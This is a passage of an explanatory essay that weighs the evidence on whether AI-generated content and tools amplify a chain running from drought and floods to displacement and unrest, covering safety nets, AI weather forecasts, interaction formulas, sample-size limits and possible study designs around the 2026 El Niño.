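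Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dry year brings ten more attacks than a normal year in each of two groups of districts. One group then gets a programme, and a dry year there now brings only four more attacks. In the other group, a dry year now brings nine more. The programme prevented five attacks rather than six, because the effect of drought shrank by one even without it. As an equation:

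harm(i, t) = β₁ × weather(i, t) + β₂ × programme(i, t) + β₃ × weather(i, t) × programme(i, t) + μ(i) + θ(t) + ε(i, t)

Here weather(i, t) measures how bad the weather was in place i at time t, and programme(i, t) is 1 if the place had the programme and 0 if not. The equation has the same form as the one for police AI in China, so a negative β₃ means the programme weakens the effect of bad weather.

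The Indian study is the most relevant to political instability. India's rural employment guarantee offered households 100 days of work a year at the minimum wage. Fetzer (2020), in *Can Workfare Programs Moderate Conflict?*, found that the relationship between rainfall and violence, much of it by Maoist insurgents, disappeared after the scheme began. According to his *Non-Technical Summary*, 1% more monsoon rain raised farm output by 0.45%, so a poor monsoon cut incomes and, before the scheme, tended to bring more attacks. Under the scheme, people took up more of the guaranteed work when the rains were poor. Farm wages also stopped falling after a bad monsoon, which helped labourers who never joined.

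The result supports the idea that drought leads to conflict mainly through lost income. Police operations could also have reduced violence in the same years, but they would not easily explain why violence stopped depending on rainfall.

Taraz (2022), in *Public works programs and agricultural risk*, found that the scheme made crop yields more sensitive to low rainfall. Labourers may have left the fields for guaranteed work in dry years, or farmers with a safer income may have taken more risks. A job guarantee can therefore keep a family solvent in a drought while the district grows less food.

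In Mexico, cash payments to poor families reduced the effect of heat on homicides, but only temporarily. The Progresa programme paid families on conditions such as sending their children to school, and provided about a quarter of poor rural households' income. *Can Social Protection Reduce Environmental Damages?* (Garg, McCord and Montfort, 2020) studied daily homicides in more than 77,000 small localities from 1998 to 2012. A 1°C rise in daily temperature increased the chance of a homicide by about 2%. The paper compared places that only just qualified for the programme with places that only just missed out, and estimated that the payments removed between half and two-thirds of this effect. The later version, *Can social protection reduce damages from higher temperatures?* (Garg, McCord and Montfort, 2025), found that the effect of heat returned to its original level within five years, even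 though the payments continued.

Heat affected homicides on the same day, too quickly for a failed harvest to be the cause. The heat probably made people more irritable, and the new income may have relieved stress only until families got used to it. Drought does its harm by removing income, which payments can replace every year, so the Mexican result is a weak reason to expect protection against drought to fade.

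The third study concerns suicide, which shows how badly a lost harvest can affect people, although it is not a form of political instability. In *Income Shocks and Suicides*, Christian, Hensel and Roth (2018) examined a programme that gave Indonesia's poorest families money equal to about 10% of their usual spending. It reduced the suicide rate by 0.36 per 100,000 people, or about 18%. A randomised trial within the programme produced a similar estimate, but the trial was too small for the result to be statistically significant.

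The payments seemed to help most in dry years, preventing about 0.3 suicides per 100,000 people in a dry year compared with 0.1 in a wet one. But this difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for local trends. In a separate survey, low rainfall increased depression among farming families but not among others, which is better evidence that money mattered.

These studies cover insurgency, murder and suicide, so only one of them tests the link from climate stress to political violence. Knox, Mysliwiec and Barnes (2025) find in *Exploring the intersections between climate, governance & conflict* that randomised evidence on this link is still limited. The average effect of climate on conflict is also modest, so even a programme that removed it completely would leave most wars unaffected.

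### Irrigation and livestock insurance

Irrigation protects income by protecting the harvest. *Can Irrigation Infrastructure Mitigate the Effect of Rainfall Shocks on Conflict?* (Gatti, Baylis and Crost, 2021) found that a one-standard-deviation fall in rainfall led to 0.29 more violent incidents a year in an average Indonesian district. Increasing irrigation by one standard deviation reduced that effect by about 36%.

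Because governments may build irrigation in places that were already calmer, Gatti and colleagues compared irrigation dams with hydropower dams, whose locations probably depend on similar political and economic conditions. Only the irrigation dams weakened the effect of rainfall. The researchers still warn that unmeasured differences between districts could explain part of the result.

The protection applied mainly to disputes over land, vigilante attacks and clashes with the police. Irrigation made little difference to ethnic or separatist violence. An earlier study of India, which Gatti and colleagues cite, also found that dams did not change the effect of rainfall on riots between Hindus and Muslims. However, *Assessing the Impact of Irrigation on Kurdish Separatism in Southeastern Turkey* (Ballinger, 2021) found that both conflict and recruitment by insurgents fell after irrigation arrived.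 The Turkish insurgency may have depended more on poor young farmers than Indonesia's ethnic conflicts did. Large dams can prevent violence in some places, but they also force people out of the valleys they flood.

In Kenya, herders can insure their animals against drought. Insurers use satellites to measure how much pasture is available and pay automatically when it falls too low, without counting dead animals. Gehring and Schaudt (2023) found in *Insuring Peace* that this insurance strongly reduced conflict caused by drought between 2001 and 2020.

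Jensen, Lopez-Rivas and colleagues, in *Weathering conflict*, followed households in Kenya and Ethiopia for 40 seasons. Insurance payouts reduced conflict during droughts, but being insured increased conflict in rainy seasons with plenty of pasture. On average, insurance still reduced conflict. Vanden Eynde and Vargas, in *Climate change, natural resources, and conflict*, interpret the increase as a risk that a secure income emboldens raiders, and recommend careful contracts and monitoring. They also describe the evidence on food aid as mixed, since some studies find that it reduces violence and others that it increases it.

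Political inclusion may matter as much as money. In the Sahel, for example, a government that represents herders may keep their routes open or settle a dispute over a well before anyone dies. But the effect of inclusion is hard to isolate, because governments that share power also differ in other ways and researchers cannot assign representation at random. The role of wealth is similarly unclear. Burke and colleagues report that heat has had a far smaller effect on conflict in Africa's richer countries since 1989, which could be due to steadier incomes, stronger states or both.

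### Support that helps people stay or leave

A safety net can reduce migration or make it affordable. India's job guarantee required people to work near home, and Clément Imbert and John Papp found that it reduced short-term migration to cities. Progresa's payments didn't tie anyone to a place in the same way, and Manuela Angelucci (2015) found that they increased migration to the United States, apparently because poor families could now pay for the journey.

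Guaranteed work might have made it unnecessary for the couple in the invented millet family to leave, while cash might have paid for the sixth bus fare. Either could have left them better off. A government that judges such programmes only by how many people stay will therefore count a payment that helps someone leave a dangerous place as a failure.

### AI forecasts of floods and rain

AI's clearest benefit so far is better warning of dangerous weather. Many rivers in poor countries have no gauges, so forecasters lack the local records that traditional models need. Grey Nearing and colleagues at Google trained an AI model on rivers with gauges and applied it to rivers without them. They reported in *Nature* in 2024 that its forecasts of extreme floods five days ahead were about as reliable as the leading global system's same-day estimates. Five days' warning is enough time to move livestock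 or send money.

Farmers need to know when the monsoon will begin, because seed sown after a first shower can die if the rain then stops. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers by text message, up to four weeks ahead. The rains came early and then stalled for about 20 days, a pause the forecasts had predicted. In telephone surveys in two states, between 31% and 52% of farmers said they had changed their planting decisions, mainly how they prepared the land and when they sowed.

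This was a very large test of whether AI forecasts can reach farmers, but it had no comparison group, so it could not show whether the forecasts raise incomes. Farmers answering a government survey may also exaggerate how useful the government's messages were. An earlier randomised trial by Fiona Burlig and colleagues provides better evidence of how forecasts affect farmers' behaviour. It covered 250 villages in the Indian state of Telangana and gave farmers in some of them a long-range monsoon forecast that did not depend on the new AI weather models. Farmers whose forecast was worse than they had expected planted less land, while those whose forecast was better than expected spent more on their crops.

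A forecast can stop a family from borrowing money for seed that will die, but it can't replace the lost harvest. Forecasts are therefore likely to do less than a job guarantee to keep drought from leading to conflict, though sending one by text message costs almost nothing. None of these studies measured violence.

### Can anyone forecast conflict?

Conflict forecasts can look accurate because most countries stay at war or at peace from one year to the next. Suppose 50 countries are at war and 100 are at peace. In the following year, 45 of the wars continue and two new ones begin. Someone who predicts that nothing will change is right about 143 of the 150 countries, or 95%, but misses both new wars. A model that makes the same predictions for the existing wars, catches both new ones and raises false alarms in ten peaceful countries is right about only 135, or 90%, but its warnings are more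 useful to anyone trying to prevent a war.

ViEWS, a forecasting system run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, predicts deaths in armed conflict each month for up to three years ahead. In 2020 its team invited other researchers to forecast how violence in Africa would change over the following months. On one of the competition's main scores, a simple forecast of no change beat every model that entered. Johannes Bracher and colleagues later pointed this out and showed that it was partly a fault of the score. Violence stays at the same level in most places in most months, so the score rewarded forecasters for predicting zero change even where there was a real risk of escalation. In a later competition, the ViEWS team asked for a range of possible death tolls with probabilities, which is more useful to an aid agency that has to prepare for the worst case.

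New outbreaks of conflict are harder to predict than continuing wars because they are rare and there is less evidence to go on. In a country at war, forecasters can use recent deaths, active armed groups and the front line, and last month's violence is a good guide to next month's. A peaceful country has none of this evidence until fighting begins. Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh call this the "hard problem" of conflict prediction. They analysed more than four million newspaper articles and found that changes in what newspapers covered helped to identify risk in countries without recent violence.

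The European Union's Global Conflict Risk Index uses economic, social, political and environmental data to estimate the risk of conflict over the next few years. The Joint Research Centre brief recommends investing more in such tools but gives no accuracy figures for the index. Slow-changing data such as income and type of government can identify countries generally at risk but are less likely to show which month fighting will start. Such data may be enough for planning an irrigation scheme, but not for deciding where to send food next week.

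Forecasts of displacement have a similar problem. The Danish Refugee Council's Foresight model, which predicts the number of displaced people in a country one to three years ahead, has had an average error of roughly 10%. These totals usually change slowly, so a low average error doesn't show that a model is useful. If a country had 1 million displaced people last year and has 1.06 million now, a forecast of "same as last year" is wrong by less than 6%. A useful model has to beat that simple forecast in years when displacement suddenly rises, as it did in Sudan in 2023. The council's wide range for this autumn's floods in East Africa better reflects the uncertainty.

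### Paying people before the flood

A forecast helps most when it triggers payments automatically. In July 2020, shortly before a flood peaked, the World Food Programme sent about $53 each to more than 23,000 households along Bangladesh's Jamuna River, where Freihardt later did his survey. Ashley Pople and colleagues compared recipients with similar households that the programme had not managed to pay. During the flood, recipients were 36% less likely to go a whole day without eating. Three months later they were still eating better, and they had lost fewer assets and taken out fewer expensive loans.

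Keeping assets matters for the later links in the cascade because a family that sells its cow to buy rice loses the milk and can no longer sell the cow to pay for a future journey. However, the households in the study that missed the payment may have differed from the recipients in other ways. The study also compared early cash with no cash, so it does not show how much of the benefit came from the timing.

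The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, tested the timing of payments more directly in north-eastern Nigeria in 2022. It randomly chose which farming households got cash before the floods and which got it afterwards. Those paid early did more to prepare and invested more in their livelihoods. Neither this trial nor the Bangladeshi study tested whether early cash prevents unrest, but the Indian evidence makes that plausible where lost farm income drives violence.

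Early payment also makes false alarms less harmful. If the flood never comes, a poor family still has $53 to spend on food or school fees. An unnecessary evacuation, by contrast, costs the family wages and makes them less likely to leave next time. Agencies can therefore pay cash on a less certain forecast than they would need to order people out of their homes, as long as they have enough money left for the floods that do come.

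### When warnings do not help

Accurate warnings are of little use if nobody pays for a response. Analysts warned of disaster in Somalia for months before the United Nations declared a famine there in July 2011. Nearly 260,000 people died. Donors were slow to provide money, and the armed group al-Shabaab restricted aid in the areas it controlled. Money ran short again during Somalia's 2026 drought, and people lost food aid that better forecasting would not have replaced.

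Spending cuts also damage forecasts. When the United States froze foreign aid in early 2025, its famine warning network went offline for months, and the household surveys it had funded in poor countries for decades lost their main source of money. AI can estimate a village's wealth from satellite images, but only after training on data from places that people have surveyed in person. The study of wealth, heat and conflict in Africa by Burke and colleagues used such estimates, from a model trained partly on the US-funded surveys. Without new surveys, researchers would not know when the estimates had become outdated.

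People may also ignore warnings they don't trust. In October 2026 an emergency manager in Alabama used a chatbot to make a graphic showing where Hurricane Isaias might bring a jet of extreme wind, and the graphic was wrong. Bittle reports that most emergency agencies don't permit staff to use generative AI, but experts think its use is already widespread. AI could help officials put jargon into plain language, especially when they have to write quickly in several languages. But a mistake in an official alert does more damage than a mistake in an anonymous post, because it gives people a reason to doubt the next warning. A meteorologist should check the facts before a chatbot simplifies the wording, and again before anyone sends the alert.

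Forecasts of displacement can help aid agencies feed people, but border forces can harm those people by using the same forecasts to stop them. Aid agencies could reduce this risk by publishing how many people are likely to need help in each district, without predicting the routes they will take. That would still be enough to decide where to send money, and if the money arrived early enough, some families might not have to leave.

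## Can the whole cascade be tested?

Most of the evidence so far concerns a single link in the cascade. A study of drought and war cannot show whether the same drought would do more harm in a country where false AI-generated videos are widespread. To find out, a researcher has to compare places with both drought and widespread false videos, places with only one of them, and places with neither.

### A formula for amplification

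Let P(c, a) be the risk of unrest in a place during a given year. The letter c is 1 if the place is under climate stress and 0 if it is not, and a is 1 or 0 in the same way for pressure from AI. Then:

amplification = P(1,1) − P(1,0) − P(0,1) + P(0,0)

The formula takes the extra risk from both pressures together and subtracts the extra risk from each one alone. It also works with counts. In the invented border town, crowding alone added two attacks, the video alone added one, and both together added ten, so the amplification is seven attacks. A result of zero would mean the combined effect is just the sum of the two separate effects. A negative result would mean each pressure adds less risk when the other is present, as might happen if surveillance keeps people from protesting during a drought.

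Epidemiologists use the same formula for diseases. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) applies it to smoking and asbestos. The risk of lung cancer was 0.11% for people exposed to neither, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. The amplification is therefore about 3 percentage points, which is most of the risk for people with both exposures.

The same data lead to the opposite conclusion when the risks are compared as ratios. Smoking alone multiplied the risk by 8.6 and asbestos alone by 6.1, so if the two effects multiplied, both exposures together would raise the risk more than fiftyfold. The actual increase was 41-fold, so by that standard the two together did less harm than expected.

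The choice between differences and ratios matters for unrest too. In an invented example, a district's yearly risk of a riot is 2%, drought alone raises it to 4% and false content alone raises it to 5%. The risk with both is 7% if the effects add up and 10% if they multiply. A researcher who observes 8.5% will conclude that the two pressures amplify each other if she compares differences, but that they weaken each other if she compares ratios. Many studies of conflict use logistic models, which measure effects as ratios of odds, so a paper could report no amplification even though the two pressures together raise the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects.

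Differences are a better guide to harm than ratios because they are measured in numbers of riots. If an agency could keep false content out of 100 districts, it would prevent three riots a year in districts without drought and four or five in districts with drought. But the ratios are 2.5 without drought and 2.1 with it, so an agency that relied on them would choose the districts without drought, where it would prevent fewer riots. VanderWeele and Knol also point out that if two exposures both have an effect, they must interact on at least one of the two scales, so a claim that climate stress and AI "interact" means little unless it specifies the scale.

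Adding more pressures quickly makes the comparison unmanageable. Climate stress plus false content, border surveillance, job loss and energy use would make five pressures and 32 combinations. *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* extends the formula to several pressures, but requires that none of them be protective. AI is protective whenever it improves a flood forecast, so it does not always meet that condition.

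### Why national conflict data cannot settle the question

A hypothetical example shows how small the effect could be. Suppose a country has a 4% chance of conflict in a given year, and climate stress raises that risk by 7%, to 4.28%. A 7% relative increase is near the middle of the range that Burke, Hsiang and Miguel project for group conflict by 2050. Suppose also that AI has no effect by itself but makes the increase from climate stress 50% larger. The risk with both is then 4.42%, which is 0.14 percentage points higher than with climate stress alone.

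Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared*, gives a rule of thumb for how much data a study needs to detect such a gap:

n = 16 × p × (1 − p) / δ²

Here n is the number of observations in each group, p is the average of the two risks and δ is the gap between them. The rule gives a study an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size at the usual 5% significance level. With p at 0.0435 and δ at 0.0014, n is about 340,000 country-years, or 680,000 across both groups.

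The world has about 195 countries, so collecting that many observations would take roughly 3,500 years. The years since 1950 provide fewer than 15,000. Chatbots have been in wide use for only about four years, which gives fewer than 800.

These figures are optimistic in one respect, because they assume AI is already known to have no effect without climate stress. A study that had to measure all four risks would need about twice as many country-years in each of four groups. Wars also tend to continue from one year to the next, so ten years of the same war provide much less information than ten separate outbreaks.

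A more severe shock would be easier to detect. If climate stress raised the risk by 14% instead of 7%, and AI again increased that effect by half, to 21%, a study would need about 90,000 country-years per group, which is still far more than exist.

Running the test anyway could be worse than not running it. Gelman (2023) calculates in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* that a study with an 80% chance of detecting a main effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half as large. When such a study does find a significant interaction, its estimate is on average more than three times the true value. If many teams looked for AI's effect in national conflict data, a few would find one by luck, and their estimates would be alarmingly large.

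Studying more common outcomes in smaller areas is much more promising. Researchers could count protests, attacks on migrants' housing, threats against relief workers, applications for aid, or moves out of a district. Suppose that protests occur in 30% of drought-stricken district-months with little false content and 35% of those with a lot. Researchers would then need only about 1,400 district-months in each group, according to Lehr's rule, and 100 districts could supply both groups in a little over two years.

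Two years of data from Germany alone were enough for Müller and Schwarz to detect an effect of Facebook on attacks on refugees, a rare crime. They followed 4,466 municipalities for 111 weeks, which gave them almost 496,000 observations. Neighbouring towns and successive weeks resemble each other, so these observations contain less information than their number suggests.

### How a chain of modest links shrinks

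Each step in the cascade usually passes on only part of the effect of the step before. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a drought increases departures from a farming district by 50%. Most of those who leave stay in their own country, so arrivals in a border town rise by only 10%. That raises attacks on newcomers by 3%. If false AI-generated content makes the residents' reaction 50% stronger, attacks rise by 4.5% instead. In a town with 20 attacks a year, that is less than one extra attack a year.

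If AI made each of the three steps 50% stronger, the effect would shrink much less along the chain, and attacks would increase by about 10% instead of 3%. The evidence gives little reason to expect this, since border surveillance probably reduces the number of people who arrive.

Parallel paths are a better reason for concern. A drought can also lead to violence without anyone moving, through lost farm income or a fight over a well. If three independent paths each have a 3% chance of ending in unrest, the chance that at least one does is almost 9%.

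Feedback can also enlarge a small effect. Manacorda and Tesei (2019) found in *Liberation Technology* that people in Africa were more likely to join protests when others did. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people protesting raised each person's own chance of taking part by about 6.5 points. If every round of new protesters had the same influence, an initial increase of one point would grow to almost three (1 + 0.65 + 0.65² and so on). If each one-point increase led to another full point, the protest would keep growing until something else stopped it.

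Thresholds make the outcome even harder to predict. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people. One would riot alone, another would join once one person was rioting, a third once two were, and so on, so all 100 would end up rioting. If the person who needed one companion were replaced by someone who needed two, only the first person would riot, even though the two crowds are almost identical.

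In a crowd like this, a single false video could be enough to start a riot, even if such videos have almost no effect on average. That isn't evidence that AI causes more riots, because the same video would do nothing in most towns, and a small push towards calm could matter just as much as one towards violence.

### Which links recent cases show

| Case | Climate stress to displacement | Arrivals to unrest | AI's part |
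|---|---|---|---|
| Syria, 2006–11 | Yes, mostly temporary and internal | Disputed | None |
| Uruguay, 2023 | No | No, people protested about water | Minor: plans for a data centre added to existing anger |
| Southport, 2024 | No climate shock | Riots followed a stabbing, not new arrivals | Minor: a false name in plain text mattered more |
| North Carolina after Helene, 2024 | Yes | No, but threats interrupted relief work | None needed: ordinary rumours were enough |
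| Torre Pacheco, 2025 | No climate shock | Violence followed an assault, not new arrivals | Minor: the main falsehood was a real video with a false caption |
| Jamaica during Melissa, 2025 | Yes | No | Fake videos reached millions, with no known effect on what people did |
| Southampton and Belfast, 2026 | No climate shock | Riots followed a sentencing and a stabbing | Clear, but of unknown size |
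| Nepal, 2026 | Yes | No | Fake videos took up officials' time |
| Somalia, 2026 | Yes, together with war and aid cuts | Not shown | None documented |

None of these cases shows the full chain, in which climate stress displaces people, their arrival leads to unrest, and AI makes the unrest worse. AI's role was clearest in Southampton and Belfast, where no drought or flood was involved. People shared plenty of false AI-generated content after the floods and storms, but no riot against displaced people followed. In Nepal, the documented burden was on the government, which held talks with Meta and TikTok to speed up the removal of AI content and fraudulent aid schemes, The New Indian Express reports.

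Uruguay comes closest to combining the pressures, with a drought, street protests and a data centre's water needs all coinciding. But the protests began before the figures for the data centre's water needs emerged, and the drought is not known to have displaced anyone.

These are among the most widely reported cases, so if the full chain were common, at least one of them would probably show it. Its absence is weaker evidence about places that few journalists visit. Fact-checkers would quickly notice a false video that set off a riot in an English city, but they might never hear of a voice message in a local language that turned a village against a camp of displaced herders. A slow cascade would also be hard to see in a list of events, because lost work and failed harvests can build up over years without a clear starting date.

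### Phones, protests and downturns in Africa

Manacorda and Tesei's study is probably the best existing model for testing amplification, although it involves neither drought nor AI. They asked whether mobile phones increase protest, and whether the effect is larger when the economy is weak. They divided Africa into squares about 55 kilometres wide and compared phone coverage with protests from 1998 to 2012.

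Phone companies build masts first in places that may already be more prone to protest. To get around this, Manacorda and Tesei used differences in lightning between places, because lightning damages phone equipment and delays coverage for reasons unrelated to politics. They also confirmed that lightning had no connection with protest before phones arrived.

When national economic growth fell by four percentage points, protests per person rose by 8% to 23% more in areas with full mobile phone coverage than in areas with none. Phones had no effect in good years, so this is amplification in the sense of the formula, whether measured by differences or ratios. People in areas with coverage also told survey interviewers that they had protested more during downturns, which suggests that phones did not just make protests more likely to reach the news.

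The same design would suit climate stress and AI. The equation would have the same form as the one for safety nets, but a drought or flood (1 or 0) would replace the weather, and access to a given AI tool (1 or 0) would replace the programme. If unrest is a simple count or a yes-or-no outcome, β₃ is the amplification. The hard part is finding something like lightning that gives some districts more access to AI than others for reasons unrelated to unrest.

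### Outages and staggered rollouts

When an AI service fails, its users lose access at a time they did not choose, and financial economists have used such outages to study how investors use AI. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) concluded from ChatGPT outages that many investors rely on the chatbot when they trade. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (Xiaoxue He) found that private investors' trading volume was 5.6% lower while ChatGPT was down.

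Unrest would be harder to study in this way. Share trading responds to an outage within minutes, but to show an effect on unrest, an outage of a few hours would have to fall just after a flood or an attack, when people are looking for someone to blame. Users can also switch to a rival chatbot. Investors can do the same, but switching matters more for unrest if only a few people have to find a false answer and post it. Müller and Schwarz had an advantage because hundreds of the outages they studied were local internet failures, which cut off particular towns while the rest of Germany stayed online. They could therefore compare towns in the same week.

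A staggered rollout lasts longer. In 2023 the petition site Change.org added a tool that drafts petitions with AI. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada got full access eleven weeks before users in Australia did. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) compared how petitions changed in those three countries with how they changed in Australia over the same weeks.

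More than half of the petitions that people wrote with access to the tool appear to have been AI-generated. The median petition grew by about 54 words, from 110, and petitions became more alike. But they were no more likely to attract ten signatures or a single comment. Independent raters judged the writing better and more persuasive, so poor quality does not explain the result.

This supports sceptics who doubt that more and better content changes what people do. AI did not increase petition signing, even though signing a petition takes far less effort than joining a riot. But the petitions competed with each other for attention, and most were about ordinary local causes, not a frightening event that everyone nearby was already discussing.

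To test the cascade, researchers would need an AI rollout that reached some districts or language communities before others, and a drought or flood that affected some, but not all, of both the early and the late ones. That would create all four groups in the formula. AI companies often launch products country by country and could help by publishing launch dates and, with suitable privacy protection, the level of use in each district.

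### The 2026 El Niño

The current El Niño offers a rare chance to test the cascade because forecasters announced it months in advance. Researchers usually arrive after a disaster and have to reconstruct what life was like before, but this time they could have measured it first. In the Migration Policy Institute's September 2026 podcast *Could a Super El Niño Displace Millions from Their Homes?*, the host said the event would probably peak around the end of the year and in early 2027. His guest, Alexander Kjærum of the Danish Refugee Council, expected floods in the Horn of Africa but drought and extreme heat in southern Africa, Central America and South-East Asia.

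In East Africa the flood season is nearly over, so the chance to collect data beforehand has mostly gone. Southern Africa harvests its main maize crop around April, which leaves a few months. A study there could proceed as follows:

1. Choose districts that forecasters expect to be dry and similar districts that they expect to have normal rain.
2. Record how many people in each district use AI tools and see AI-generated content, before the harvest fails.
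3. Publish the outcomes, the size of the areas and the formula in advance, so that nobody can choose them afterwards to suit the results.
4. Count protests, attacks and departures every week until well after the harvest.
5. Compare districts that had both pressures, one of them, or neither.

The third step is especially important because, as Inside Climate News also notes, the evidence for a drought threshold in the May 2026 El Niño study changed with the size of the areas analyzed. A team that tried several sizes and reported only one could easily find a threshold that does not exist.

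Even this study would face serious problems. Districts where people use more AI are usually richer and more urban, so the comparison would still need something like lightning or a staggered rollout. Aid agencies may also send money to the districts with the worst forecasts, which would hide some of the harm. *El Niño Will Supercharge Shocks Like the Iran War* (Ellison, 2026) points out that the El Niño coincides with fuel shortages and rising food prices caused by the war in Iran. Comparing districts in the same month removes the effect of a price rise that affects them all equally, but not of one that hits remote districts harder because their food travels further.

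A randomised trial would avoid many of these problems. An aid agency can randomly assign protection, whereas causing a drought or spreading lies would be unethical. Some villages could get cash before a flood, some a trusted radio service that corrects rumours, some both, and some neither until later. If lost income and false content amplify each other, removing either one should also reduce the harm the other does. Such a trial could test the link between hardship and rumours, but it could test AI's share of that link only if the researchers also recorded which rumours people had made with AI.

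### Simulations and expert surveys

A simulation can show what follows from a set of assumptions, such as how many towns would riot if people had certain thresholds and each video moved them slightly, but not whether the assumptions are true. Uncertainty also grows quickly along a chain. If each of three links could be half or twice as strong as a researcher's best guess, the combined effect could be anything from an eighth of the estimate to eight times as much. In the invented border town, attacks could therefore rise by anything from 0.4% to 24%.

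Simulations are more useful for deciding what to measure. A researcher can run the model thousands of times, varying one link at a time, to see which link changes the result most. If the result depends mainly on how residents react to arrivals, better data on that reaction would help more than a better drought model. A simulation should also reproduce past events before anyone uses it to predict new ones. Most models of climate migration have either not been tested this way or have failed.

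Expert surveys collect opinions about links that nobody has measured. The best known is the World Economic Forum's survey for its *Global Risks Report 2024* (2024) and later editions. Respondents rate the severity of 34 risks and say which ones they think are connected. In the January 2024 edition, they ranked harmful outcomes of AI 29th over two years. Over ten years, they ranked extreme weather first, harmful outcomes of AI 6th and involuntary migration 7th.

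These answers are poor evidence about the cascade, though they can affect budgets and laws. Respondents expected 33 of the 34 risks to be more severe over ten years than over two, which looks more like general pessimism than a judgement about particular causes. A line between two risks on the Forum's map means that many people believe the two are connected, perhaps because they have read earlier editions of the report. Because severity is a score rather than a countable event, nobody can check afterwards who was right.

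The survey would be much more informative if it asked for the four numbers in the formula. Experts could estimate the chance of a riot in a named district within six months in each of four situations: with a drought, with a surge of false AI-generated content, with both, and with neither. The 2019 assessment of climate and conflict included two researchers who had publicly disagreed before they took part, and its questions about probability still produced figures that both could endorse. For AI, researchers could go further and score each expert's forecast after the six months, for whichever situation had occurred. The experts with the best records would then be worth asking about the other three.
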